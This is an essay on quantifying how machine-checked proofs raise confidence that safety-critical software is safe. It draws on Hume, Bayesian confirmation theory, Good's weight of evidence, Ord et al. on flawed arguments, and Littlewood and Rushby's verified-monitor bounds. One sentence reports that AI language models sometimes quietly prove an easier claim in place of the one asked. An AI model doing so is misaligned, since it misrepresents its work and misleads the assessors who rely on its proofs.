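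The argument about physical causes cannot justify ranking proof below testing. The computer scientist Ralph Johnson pointed out in the same discussion that nothing, including testing, gives an absolute guarantee of performance. After many successful fillings, the tank's owner still has to infer what will happen on the next one. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing. The seL4 developers still test the code that their proofs assume is correct, and they also test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended.

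If a proof is inconclusive evidence, the reasons for doubting that it applies should affect how much an assessor relies on it. Rushby says most verification researchers were unmoved by Fetzer's argument because they already knew about these hazards. He recommends that assessors let the hazards lower the probability they give to the software being free of faults, rather than ignore them or make heroic efforts to eliminate them.

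## How a proof can raise the probability that a system is safe

Rushby advises assessors to lower their probability that software is free of faults to account for the hazards of verification. This advice assumes that an assessor can remain uncertain after seeing a valid proof, and that the proof can still change the probability by a sensible amount. Philosophers have found difficulties with both assumptions.

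### Certain rules and fallible people

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, "Of scepticism with regard to reason") that the rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible" but that people sometimes misapply them. He argued that anyone who reaches a result by these rules should therefore also judge how often such reasoning has gone wrong before, and concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

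He supported this with examples of how people treat calculations. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it and when his friends approve, and is highest once the learned world has accepted it. Merchants with long accounts lay them out in a way that gives more assurance than the accountant's skill alone, rather than relying on the certainty of arithmetic. De Millo and colleagues later relied on the approval of other mathematicians. A proof assistant is closer to the merchants' method.

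Small risks of error add up over a long argument. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) points out that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not. At the same rate per line, the 480,000 lines of specification and proof for seL4 would almost certainly contain a mistake. When a machine checks the proof, the remaining risk is a fault in the proof checker's kernel. A longer proof has more opportunities to trigger such a fault, but the risk does not build up line by line as it does with human error.

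### Doubts about doubts

Hume then argued that people who doubt their reasoning should also doubt their estimate of how reliable it is, then doubt their assessment of that estimate, and so on without end. He thought that each new doubt weakens the original belief, and that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions. The rules of logic would then lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence". If this were right, an assessor who began to discount the tank proof would have no reason to stop, and would end up with no confidence in the tests either.

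However, an endless series of doubts need not reduce a probability to zero. If the first doubt multiplies it by 0.99, the second by 0.9999, the third by 0.999999 and so on, it never falls below 0.989 of its starting value. Doubt about an estimate also need not lower it, because the true value can be higher or lower. If an engineer puts a checker's reliability at 99 percent, then decides it is equally likely to be 98 or 100 percent, she should still use 99 percent.

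The regress also leaves out the chance that a belief is true even though the judgement supporting it was bad. Suppose that a judgement has a 99 percent chance of being right if the judgement one level up is right, and a 50 percent chance if it is wrong, and that this holds at every level. The probability $p$ then settles where

$$p = 0.99\,p + 0.5\,(1 - p),$$

which gives about 0.98. The philosophers Atkinson and Peijnenburg likewise consider the regress invalid as it stands. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument*, discusses the standard objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability, and adds that reason does not oblige anyone to keep reflecting.

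Hume did not accept the sceptical conclusion. He thought that people can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that after one or two rounds these reflections become too strained to affect what anyone believes. An assessor can keep Hume's first correction, which is to ask how often arguments of this kind fail, and stop when another round would barely change the answer.

### Why a theorem seems to teach nothing

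Modern probability theory creates the opposite difficulty, because it seems to imply that a proof can never change anyone's confidence. Its standard rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, since a logical truth holds in every possible state of the world. Let $T$ be a theorem and $S$ the claim that a system is safe. If $P(T) = 1$ before anyone proves $T$, then learning $T$ leaves the probability of $S$ where it was:

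$$P(S \mid T) = \frac{P(S \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} = P(S).$$

Whether the model of the tank program meets its specification is a question of logic. An ideal reasoner who had read both would already know the answer and would learn nothing from the proof. Philosophers call this ideal *logical omniscience*.

Real people fall far short of the logical omniscience that the rules of probability require. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability then require a person to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objected that not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational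 than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber was trying to explain how a fact scientists already know can be evidence for a theory. In 1915, Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. This could raise his confidence because he had learned that his theory implied the oddity. Similarly, the tank's owner has had the program and the specification for months, and the proof adds only that the program satisfies the specification.

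One remedy is to relax the rules for people who have not yet worked out the logic. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only after the person has proved it. Garber developed a version for use on one problem at a time. He treated "A entails B", written $A \vdash B$, as a single sentence with no internal structure, which could be true or false as far as the reasoner knew. He imposed one condition to make the symbol behave like implication:

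$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } A \vdash B) = P(A \text{ and } A \vdash B).$$

Anyone certain of $A$ and of $A \vdash B$ must also be certain of $B$. Garber proved that, under this condition, all sentences of the form $A \vdash B$ can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, except where $A$ is a tautology and $B$ a contradiction. An assessor may therefore give "this program meets its specification" a probability of 0.9 and update it in the usual way after seeing a proof. The method does not determine whether the starting probability should be 0.9 or 0.5. Garber compared it to a hand-held calculator, into which the user enters the initial beliefs.

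Garrabrant and colleagues sought a principled way to produce such figures. In their scheme, each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is its probability. They require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that it eventually assigns a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being a 7. If a program only ever gives outputs in a certain range, the algorithm also learns this in good time. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), the framework can give a positive probability even to statements that nobody could prove. But its guarantees apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". The framework is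 good evidence that uncertainty about theorems can be rational, but it can't provide a probability for the tank.

### The checker's answer as an observation

An assessor can avoid most of this difficulty by treating "the checker accepted this proof" as an observed event, like a thermometer reading. Unlike a logical truth, this event might not have happened, because the engineers could have run out of time or the computer could have broken down. Someone who could work out every consequence of the program's text would still learn almost nothing from the event. But an assessor who knows only the type of system, the team and its methods can reasonably ask how often such a team would get a proof accepted if its system were safe, and how often if it were not.

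Suppose "unsafe" means that the tank's design has a flaw that will make the tank overflow at some time in service, and that the owner initially puts the chance of this at 0.2. If the design is safe, the team has a 0.8 chance of getting a proof accepted, because it can't always find one. If the design is unsafe, the chance is 0.02, because a proof would be accepted only if the specification was wrong, an assumption was false or the checker was faulty. These figures are illustrative.

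Out of 1,000 such projects, 800 would be safe, and 640 of those would get an accepted proof. Of the 200 unsafe projects, 4 would get one. Only 4 of the 644 projects with an accepted proof would therefore be unsafe, so an accepted proof lowers the chance that the tank is unsafe from 0.2 to about 0.006.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying it by the initial odds that the tank is safe gives the final odds:

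$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.8}{0.02} = 4 \times 40 = 160.$$

If unsafe systems get accepted proofs with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02, then 40 of the 200 unsafe projects have one, and the chance that a system with a proof is unsafe rises to 40 in 680, or about 0.06. This is almost ten times as high as before, even though the owner may have exactly the same theorem and the same message from the checker. One possible cause is that AI language models sometimes replace a claim with an easier one and prove that instead, as *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) reports.

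Raising the other figure, the probability that a safe system gets a proof, can help much less. Even if every safe system got one, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 40 to 50. An assessor should therefore spend most of their time examining how an unsafe system could get an accepted proof.

A missing proof is also evidence. In the first version of the example, 160 safe projects and 196 unsafe ones have no proof, so failing to produce one raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 0.2 to 0.55. The increase is this large because the team can usually prove that a safe design is safe. If it proved only a tenth of them, failure would raise the chance only to about 0.21. Tegmark and Omohundro's suspicion of unproved systems is therefore more reasonable for a small controller than for software that nobody yet knows how to verify.

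### Two meanings of weight

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, when Turing was already using likelihood ratios to decide between hypotheses. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of evidence that $E$ provides for a claim $H$ as the logarithm of the ratio:

$$W = \log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Turing called the unit for weight of evidence a ban. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which Good considered about the smallest amount of evidence a person can notice.

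A likelihood ratio of 40 is about 16 decibans. If the system initially has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, and a safe system has a 0.8 chance of getting an accepted proof, the strength of the proof as evidence varies as follows.

| Chance of an accepted proof if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Remaining chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 400 | 26 | 0.0006 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 16 | 0.006 |
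| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Good uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six is worth 3 decibans in favour of loading, and any other result is worth about 1 against. The weights from many rolls can be added together because one roll does not affect the next, whichever die it is.

Repeated checks of a proof are rarely so independent. Suppose that 0.019 of the 0.02 comes from wrong specifications and false assumptions, and 0.001 from bugs in the checker. A second, unrelated checker can remove at most the 0.001, which raises the likelihood ratio from 40 to about 42, a gain of 0.2 decibans. An assessor who counted the second acceptance as independent evidence would instead add 16 decibans. Asking someone else to write the specification from scratch would probably be more informative. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) gives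 a formal argument that several distinct lines of reasoning should raise confidence in a mathematical claim, if each is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false.

Turing also noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false claim averages exactly 1. In the tank example, an unsafe system has a 0.02 chance of producing a ratio of 40 in favour of safety and a 0.98 chance of producing a ratio of about 0.2, so the average is 1. Strong evidence for a false claim is therefore rare, but when it occurs it greatly raises confidence in that claim. The four owners whose unsafe tanks have accepted proofs will be as confident as the 640 whose tanks have accepted proofs and are safe.

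Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, used "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. In his metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference. He described two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white may be one half for both urns, but the judgement about the first has more weight.

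Suppose an inspector finds the tank's sensor better than expected and its valve worse, and the two findings cancel out. The inspection adds weight in Keynes's sense but no net weight in Good's. An accepted proof can add many decibans even though nobody has looked at the plant. Keynes was unsure whether his kind of weight had much practical importance. Teddy Seidenfeld, in a comment published with Good's paper, suggested that it might help people decide when they have enough evidence to act, which a regulator also has to decide.

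### When the argument may be flawed

A safety report that gives a tiny probability of disaster raises the same problem as a proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports on catastrophic risks. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with $A$ true or with $A$ false, so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

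Writing each joint probability as a product gives their formula:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose this is one in a billion, and a reader thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the reader also puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the second term, so better calculations that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.1 percent.

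A claimed risk far below the chance of a flawed argument therefore provides little information. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having reasoned correctly. An earlier analysis for another accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. Five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's long survival, but people could not have observed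 anything else, since they exist only where their planet has survived.

If a safety proof is sound ($A$), it rules out the failure ($X$), so $P(X \mid A) = 0$ and the remaining risk is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$. Engineers who estimate the chance that software is perfect divide the risk in a similar way.

This agrees with the calculation for the tank. Suppose that 2 percent of projects, safe and unsafe alike, get a flawed argument past the checker. Then about 20 of the 644 accepted proofs, or 3.1 percent, are flawed. An owner who learned that the argument was flawed would return to the initial probability of 0.2, and 3.1 percent of 0.2 is about 0.006, as before.

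Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. Writing $T$ and $M$ for the adequacy of the theory and model and $C$ for the correctness of the calculation, they get

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The physics they relied on was adequate, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, by contrast, failed because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

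In a verified system, the deduction corresponds to the calculation, and machine checking makes errors in it very unlikely. Row-hammer attacks are closer to Kelvin's mistake, because they exploit a physical effect that the proofs assumed would not occur. If an assessor puts the three probabilities at 0.99, 0.98 and, for the deduction, 0.9999, the argument has a 97.01 percent chance of being sound. Complete certainty about the deduction would raise this only to 97.02 percent.

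### The term that nobody knows

One objection is that nobody knows $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$. An assessor can guess from past errors how often arguments fail, but has little basis for estimating how likely $X$ is if this argument has failed in some unidentified way. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate.

Even without an estimate, we know the term lies between 0 and 1, so the remaining risk after a proof is at most $P(\text{not } A)$. The earlier limit of 3.5 percent for the tank is this worst case, in which any false premise is certain to cause trouble. A limit that high may be acceptable for a garden pond, but not for a chemical plant.

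An assessor can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how low the chance of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the feared disaster would kill everyone on Earth. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They found no grounds for assuming such a low figure without a separate argument.

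Suppose the tank's regulator allows a one in 10,000 chance of overflow and the proof has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. The chance of overflow given a flaw must then be at most 1 percent, and a well-maintained overflow pipe could justify that figure. If the owner removes the pipe because of the proof, as in De Millo and colleagues' Titanic effect, the chance of a flaw, $P(\text{not } A)$, stays the same, but a flaw becomes much more likely to lead to an overflow.

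The essayist Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that flawed proofs seem to have true conclusions much more often than false ones, though he admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The accelerator case fits this pattern, since Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. But the pattern may not hold in engineering. If a specification leaves out a dangerous condition, that omission may be the reason the system is unsafe, and the chance of failure could be much higher than for an average unproved system.

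*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, replies more generally that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when people have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to report it to three decimal places. The objection is valid against anyone who presents 0.006 as a measured property of the tank. It does not help defend a claim of one in a billion, which would be right only if the unknown term were extremely small.

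Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate becomes

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still about a hundred times the original figure. Doubting the correction reduces it by a factor of ten but does not restore the report's number, and, contrary to what Hume feared, it does not start a slide towards believing nothing.

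## Estimating the probability that verified software will never fail

Ord and colleagues split the risk of disaster according to whether the safety argument is sound. A group of reliability engineers similarly split the risk of software failure according to whether the software is *perfect*, meaning it will never fail in its intended use. Rushby credits the idea to Bev Littlewood of City University in London, who published it in 2000. Bertolino and Strigini had already worked out how a probability of perfection relates to a failure rate in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998).

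These engineers were trying to connect two kinds of claim found in safety standards, target failure rates and required development tasks. For the most dangerous failures of a commercial aircraft, the target is about one in a billion per flight hour, which is far too low to measure by testing. DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software when Rushby was writing, therefore listed development tasks instead. It set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be "catastrophic". Rushby matches these grades to failure rates of about $10^{-5}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ per hour, and asks how eight extra objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable. More plausibly, they raise the chance that the software has no faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini report that people who build or approve life-critical software already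 think of an additional verification step this way.

### Perfect software and correct software

Software is correct if it meets its written requirements. It is perfect only if those requirements are also right, or if no mistake in them ever causes a failure. A program that keeps the tank's valve shut forever is correct according to the tank theorem, but imperfect if the tank feeds a sprinkler system.

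Software can also be perfect without meeting its formal specification. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), gives the example of a program that calculates sines. If users can tolerate errors of up to 5 percent, a program with errors of up to 3 percent is perfect, but it violates a formal specification that allows only 1 percent.

An assessor can limit the claim to dangerous failures, so that a misspelt message on the control panel doesn't count against the software. Failures of physical parts, such as a loose sensor cable, need a separate estimate.

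Estimating the probability that a program is perfect is most useful for systems that have to work a great many times. Bertolino and Strigini consider a fleet of 400 airliners, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. If a critical program fails on one flight in ten million, the fleet still has a 30 percent chance of at least one failure. For a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, even a failure rate of one in a billion trips leaves only a 5 percent chance of no failures. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the program is perfect can estimate at least a 90 percent chance that either fleet will never experience a failure, because perfect software never fails, however often it is used.

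Bertolino and Strigini thought that confidence above 90 percent could be reasonable for very simple programs that people had checked with great effort. Their example is a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit, which is almost exactly what the tank program does. They thought even moderate confidence was very hard to justify for anything much more complicated.

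### The programs that might have been written

A finished program is either perfect or not, but its perfection can still have a probability. One way to define it is to imagine all the programs that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written to solve the same problem. The probability of imperfection is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population has a fault that would cause a failure. If 1,000 such teams wrote controllers for the tank and five of the controllers were imperfect, the probability would be about 0.005. The probability depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the methods.

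Zhao distinguishes the share of imperfect programs in a population from an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. The share is a fact about the world, so an assessor can be uncertain about it and learn about it from earlier projects. Confidence in one program is itself a degree of belief, and Zhao thinks it makes no sense to be uncertain about it in the same way. Evidence about the particular program, such as an accepted proof, directly affects this confidence.

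With either meaning, the calculation follows the one for safety arguments. Perfect software never fails, so the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is

$$P(\text{fail}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect}).$$

The first factor on the right is as hard to estimate as the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument. The engineers avoid estimating it by assuming the worst, that imperfect software fails on every demand. The factor is then 1, and

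$$P(\text{fail}) \le P(\text{imperfect}).$$

For the tank, this gives a failure probability of at most 0.005. If imperfect controllers failed on only one demand in 100, the true probability would be 0.00005, so the bound can be much too high.

In the worst case, faulty software is certain to fail. Bertolino and Strigini point out that this was true of the software error that destroyed the Ariane V rocket. They recommend realistic testing even for software that is probably perfect, because a single test can show whether a program is in this "perfectly unreliable" class.

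### Turning confidence into a chance of failure

Assessors more often express confidence in a low failure rate than in perfection. In the early 1990s, the designers of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England needed a computer system to shut down the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was at most one failure per 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that assessors were reasonably confident the failure probability was below one in 10,000, so the margin was large enough to treat a weaker claim of one in 1,000 as true.

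Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is below $y$, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this statement puts the failure probability at $y$ if the claim is true and at 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x\cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

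For example, an assessor might be 99 percent sure that the tank's controller fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Then $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.0005$, and the bound is

$$0.01 + 0.0005 - 0.000005 = 0.010495.$$

The assessor can guarantee only that the probability of failure is no higher than about one in 95, because the 1 percent doubt adds twenty times as much to this bound as the claimed failure rate does. Even if the assessor were 99 percent confident that a replacement controller would fail on fewer than one demand in a million, the bound would fall only to 0.010001, or about one in 100.

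The informal reasoning about Sizewell B therefore requires far more confidence than "reasonably confident" suggests. To guarantee a failure probability no higher than one in 1,000, the assessor has to be 99.91 percent sure that it is no higher than one in 10,000.

If $y$ is zero, the claim is that the software is perfect, and the bound becomes $x$, the doubt about perfection. The earlier result, that the chance of failure is at most the chance of imperfection, is a special case of this one. Bishop and colleagues also consider an assessor who gives perfection a probability $\theta$ as part of the overall confidence $1-x$, which lowers the bound by $\theta y$. In the tank example, a 90 percent belief in perfection lowers the bound only from 0.010495 to 0.010045, because the 1 percent chance that the controller is very bad remains.

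Bishop and colleagues conclude that the bound alone is too pessimistic to be of much practical use, though even a short record of failure-free operation improves it greatly. They suspect experts would find it easier to justify some belief in perfection than a belief in an extremely small failure rate. An expert can point to simple functions, a simple design and a proof as reasons to think the developers got everything right. It is harder to explain why a program that surely contains faults should fail only once in a hundred million demands.

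### Adding a simple monitor to a complex system

Sizewell B's reactor could be shut down by either a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code or a much simpler hard-wired system. The reactor would fail to stop only if both systems failed on the same demand.

If the two systems failed independently, an assessor could multiply their failure probabilities. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that this assumption is unsafe, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the rest. Each program then has a failure probability of 0.001, which suggests that both will fail together on one demand in a million. But on a hard demand the chance that both fail is 0.01, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000. The general formula for two programs, $A$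 and $B$, is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p'_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p'_B$ are the two failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the programs' chances of failing on a given demand, which depend on the demand's difficulty. The covariance measures how much the same demands tend to be difficult for both programs. Assessors seldom know it, and in the example it accounts for 99 percent of the result.

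Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to do without the covariance when one of the systems is simple enough to have a realistic chance of being perfect. Suppose the tank's owner installs a large program that schedules deliveries and controls the inflow, and keeps the small verified program as a monitor with its own sensor and shut-off valve. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the large program, $A$, fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the monitor, $B$, is imperfect. The tank can overflow only if both programs fail. The monitor can fail only if it is imperfect, so

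$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}).$$

The right-hand side is equal to

$$P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ is imperfect}).$$

Whether the monitor is imperfect is a fact about the whole program that stays the same from one demand to the next. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether this demand is a hard one for the large program. The first factor is therefore just $p_A$, and

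$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

If the large program fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. The calculation doesn't depend on how often an imperfect monitor fails, because it assumes that such a monitor fails whenever the large program does.

The derivation would not work if "the monitor is perfect" were replaced by "the monitor has a valid proof", because a monitor with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the proof as evidence when estimating $p_B$.

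### Doubts that the two systems share

The multiplication is valid when both probabilities are known. A real assessor is uncertain about them, and may have beliefs about the two that depend on each other. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers understood the tank's requirements well. In that case $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both 0.001, and otherwise both are 0.01. The average of each is 0.0019, and multiplying these averages gives about 3.6 in a million. But the correct calculation multiplies the two probabilities within each case before averaging:

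$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0000109.$$

This is three times as high because the large program is less reliable in the case where the monitor is more likely to be imperfect.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such dependence can come only from faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They considered whether the hard parts of the problem might also connect the two beliefs, but thought this unlikely because a machine-checked proof is equally credible for hard and easy cases. Their solution is to collect all the shared doubts into one probability, $C$, and to assume the worst if any of them is justified. The large program then fails on every demand and the monitor is imperfect, so the system always fails. With the shared doubts removed, the assessor can treat the remaining beliefs as independent:

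$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates of the two probabilities, supposing that there is no shared fault.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$ and $10^{-3}$ for each of the others, which gives a total of about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Shared doubts make up about nine tenths of this. Improving both systems tenfold would reduce the product from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ but the total only to about $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The value of $C$ comes from a recommendation in British nuclear practice that assessors claim no probability lower than $10^{-5}$ for faults with a common cause. The recommendation is a deliberate limit on claims and is not based on failure counts.

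Littlewood and Rushby say this result may mean that their method is unsuitable for systems that need extremely low failure rates, or that people should be sceptical of anyone who claims such rates. The second interpretation is more convincing, since any other method would also have to account for a requirement that everyone misunderstood. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system had selected as healthier could not send its commands. A separate backup should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the display system ignored that warning unless both computers had failed. The requirements were wrong, so better programming of each part would not have helped.

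A monitor can also act when it shouldn't. The large program provides no protection against these false alarms, so the assessor can't multiply the monitor's chance of imperfection by the large program's chance of failure. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection may be low enough for missed emergencies, but a monitor whose false alarms are dangerous may need a chance nearer one in a million.

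They describe an accident of this kind. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled, and its main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. It was designed to treat such data as implausible and as a sign that an electronic data link had failed, so it triggered a reset. The data were accurate, and the monitor worked as specified.

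Littlewood and Rushby decided that perfection is the wrong standard for a rule like this one, which infers a physical event from sensor data. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, so the assessor should add its failure rate to that of the monitor's software.

### Rushby's estimates for a verified monitor

To use the two-system formula, an assessor needs to estimate the probability that a verified monitor is imperfect. Rushby estimates it from the ways verification can go wrong. He leaves out wrong requirements, which the two-system calculation includes in $C$. He also leaves out contradictory specifications, from which anyone can prove anything, because engineers can rule them out by constructing an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. Three sources of doubt remain, which Rushby ranks from personal experience.

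Rushby puts incorrect formalisation first. Researchers used automated tools to analyse a set of specifications previously checked only by hand and found flaws in most of them. Not every flaw matters, however. Other people found mistakes in some of his own specifications, but none invalidated his theorems. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it. For the tank, an engineer could try to prove that the valve is open when the reading is 50. The attempt would fail and reveal that the specification permits a valve that never opens.

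Incomplete coverage comes second. The largest gap is usually between the most detailed description engineers have verified and the code the computer runs. Rushby suggests generating tests from that description and running them on the real equipment. Unsound tools are a distant third. In 2009, Rushby knew of no larger project that had used a false theorem from a major verification system, though that judgement needs checking against the later record of proof checkers.

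Rushby then supposes that the complex system has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$. He proposes a budget of $10^{-4}$ for the chance that the verified monitor is imperfect, which gives a product of $10^{-8}$. He considers the following estimates achievable.

| Source of doubt | Estimated probability | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect formalisation | About $10^{-4}$ | Trying to prove expected consequences, running the specification |
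| Incomplete coverage | About $10^{-4}$ | Testing on the real equipment and other scrutiny |
| Unsound tools | $10^{-5}$ or less | A small or verified kernel, several independent checkers |

These add up to $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, about twice the budget. The failure probability for the whole system would then be about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, before adding shared doubts. Rushby gives only orders of magnitude, so this discrepancy matters less than the fact that the figures come from expert judgement rather than a record of verified programs. To confirm directly that formalisation goes wrong only once in 10,000 times, researchers would have to follow tens of thousands of comparable projects. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting statistics on how often formal methods miss defects. Rushby called for trials on real systems to reveal where such probabilities are difficult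 to assign, and left open whether an assessor could credibly claim $10^{-6}$. Other researchers doubt that assessors should state such numbers at all.

The ranking is easier to defend than the figures, and it helps an owner decide where to focus effort. Eliminating all doubt about the tools would reduce the total by only 5 percent, while halving the chance of incorrect formalisation would reduce it by 24 percent.

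### How an accepted proof changes the estimate

Rushby's figures describe an assessor's belief after verification. Zhao starts with the belief held before verification and calculates how much an accepted proof should change it. The result depends on how closely meeting the specification corresponds to being perfect. Let $a$ be the probability that the program is perfect but violates a specification that is too strict, and $b$ the probability that it is imperfect but meets a faulty specification. The second case can arise when the programmer and the author of the specification make the same mistake.

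Let $\theta$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the program is perfect. The probability that it is both perfect and meets the specification is then $\theta - a$, and the probability that it meets the specification at all is $m = \theta - a + b$. The tool can also make mistakes. Let $t_1$ be the chance that it rejects a program that meets the specification, and $t_2$ the chance that it accepts one that does not. Zhao's result, slightly rearranged, is

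$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-t_1)(\theta-a) + t_2\,a}{(1-t_1)\,m + t_2\,(1-m)}.$$

The probability that a program is perfect, given that the verification tool accepts it, is the probability that the program is perfect and the tool accepts it, divided by the probability that the tool accepts it.

For example, suppose the assessor is initially 80 percent confident that the program is perfect, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$. Suppose also that the tool rejects a fifth of the programs that meet their specification and accepts one in 1,000 of those that don't. An accepted proof then raises the assessor's confidence to 98.6 percent. With a tool that never accepted a false claim, the result would still round to 98.6 percent. With the original tool but no chance of a shared mistake, so that $b = 0$, it would be 99.96 percent. In this example, as in Rushby's ranking, a faulty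 specification matters much more than a faulty tool.

Zhao also shows that an accepted proof does not always raise confidence. With a reasonably reliable tool, it does so only if

$$b < \frac{(1-\theta)(\theta-a)}{\theta}.$$

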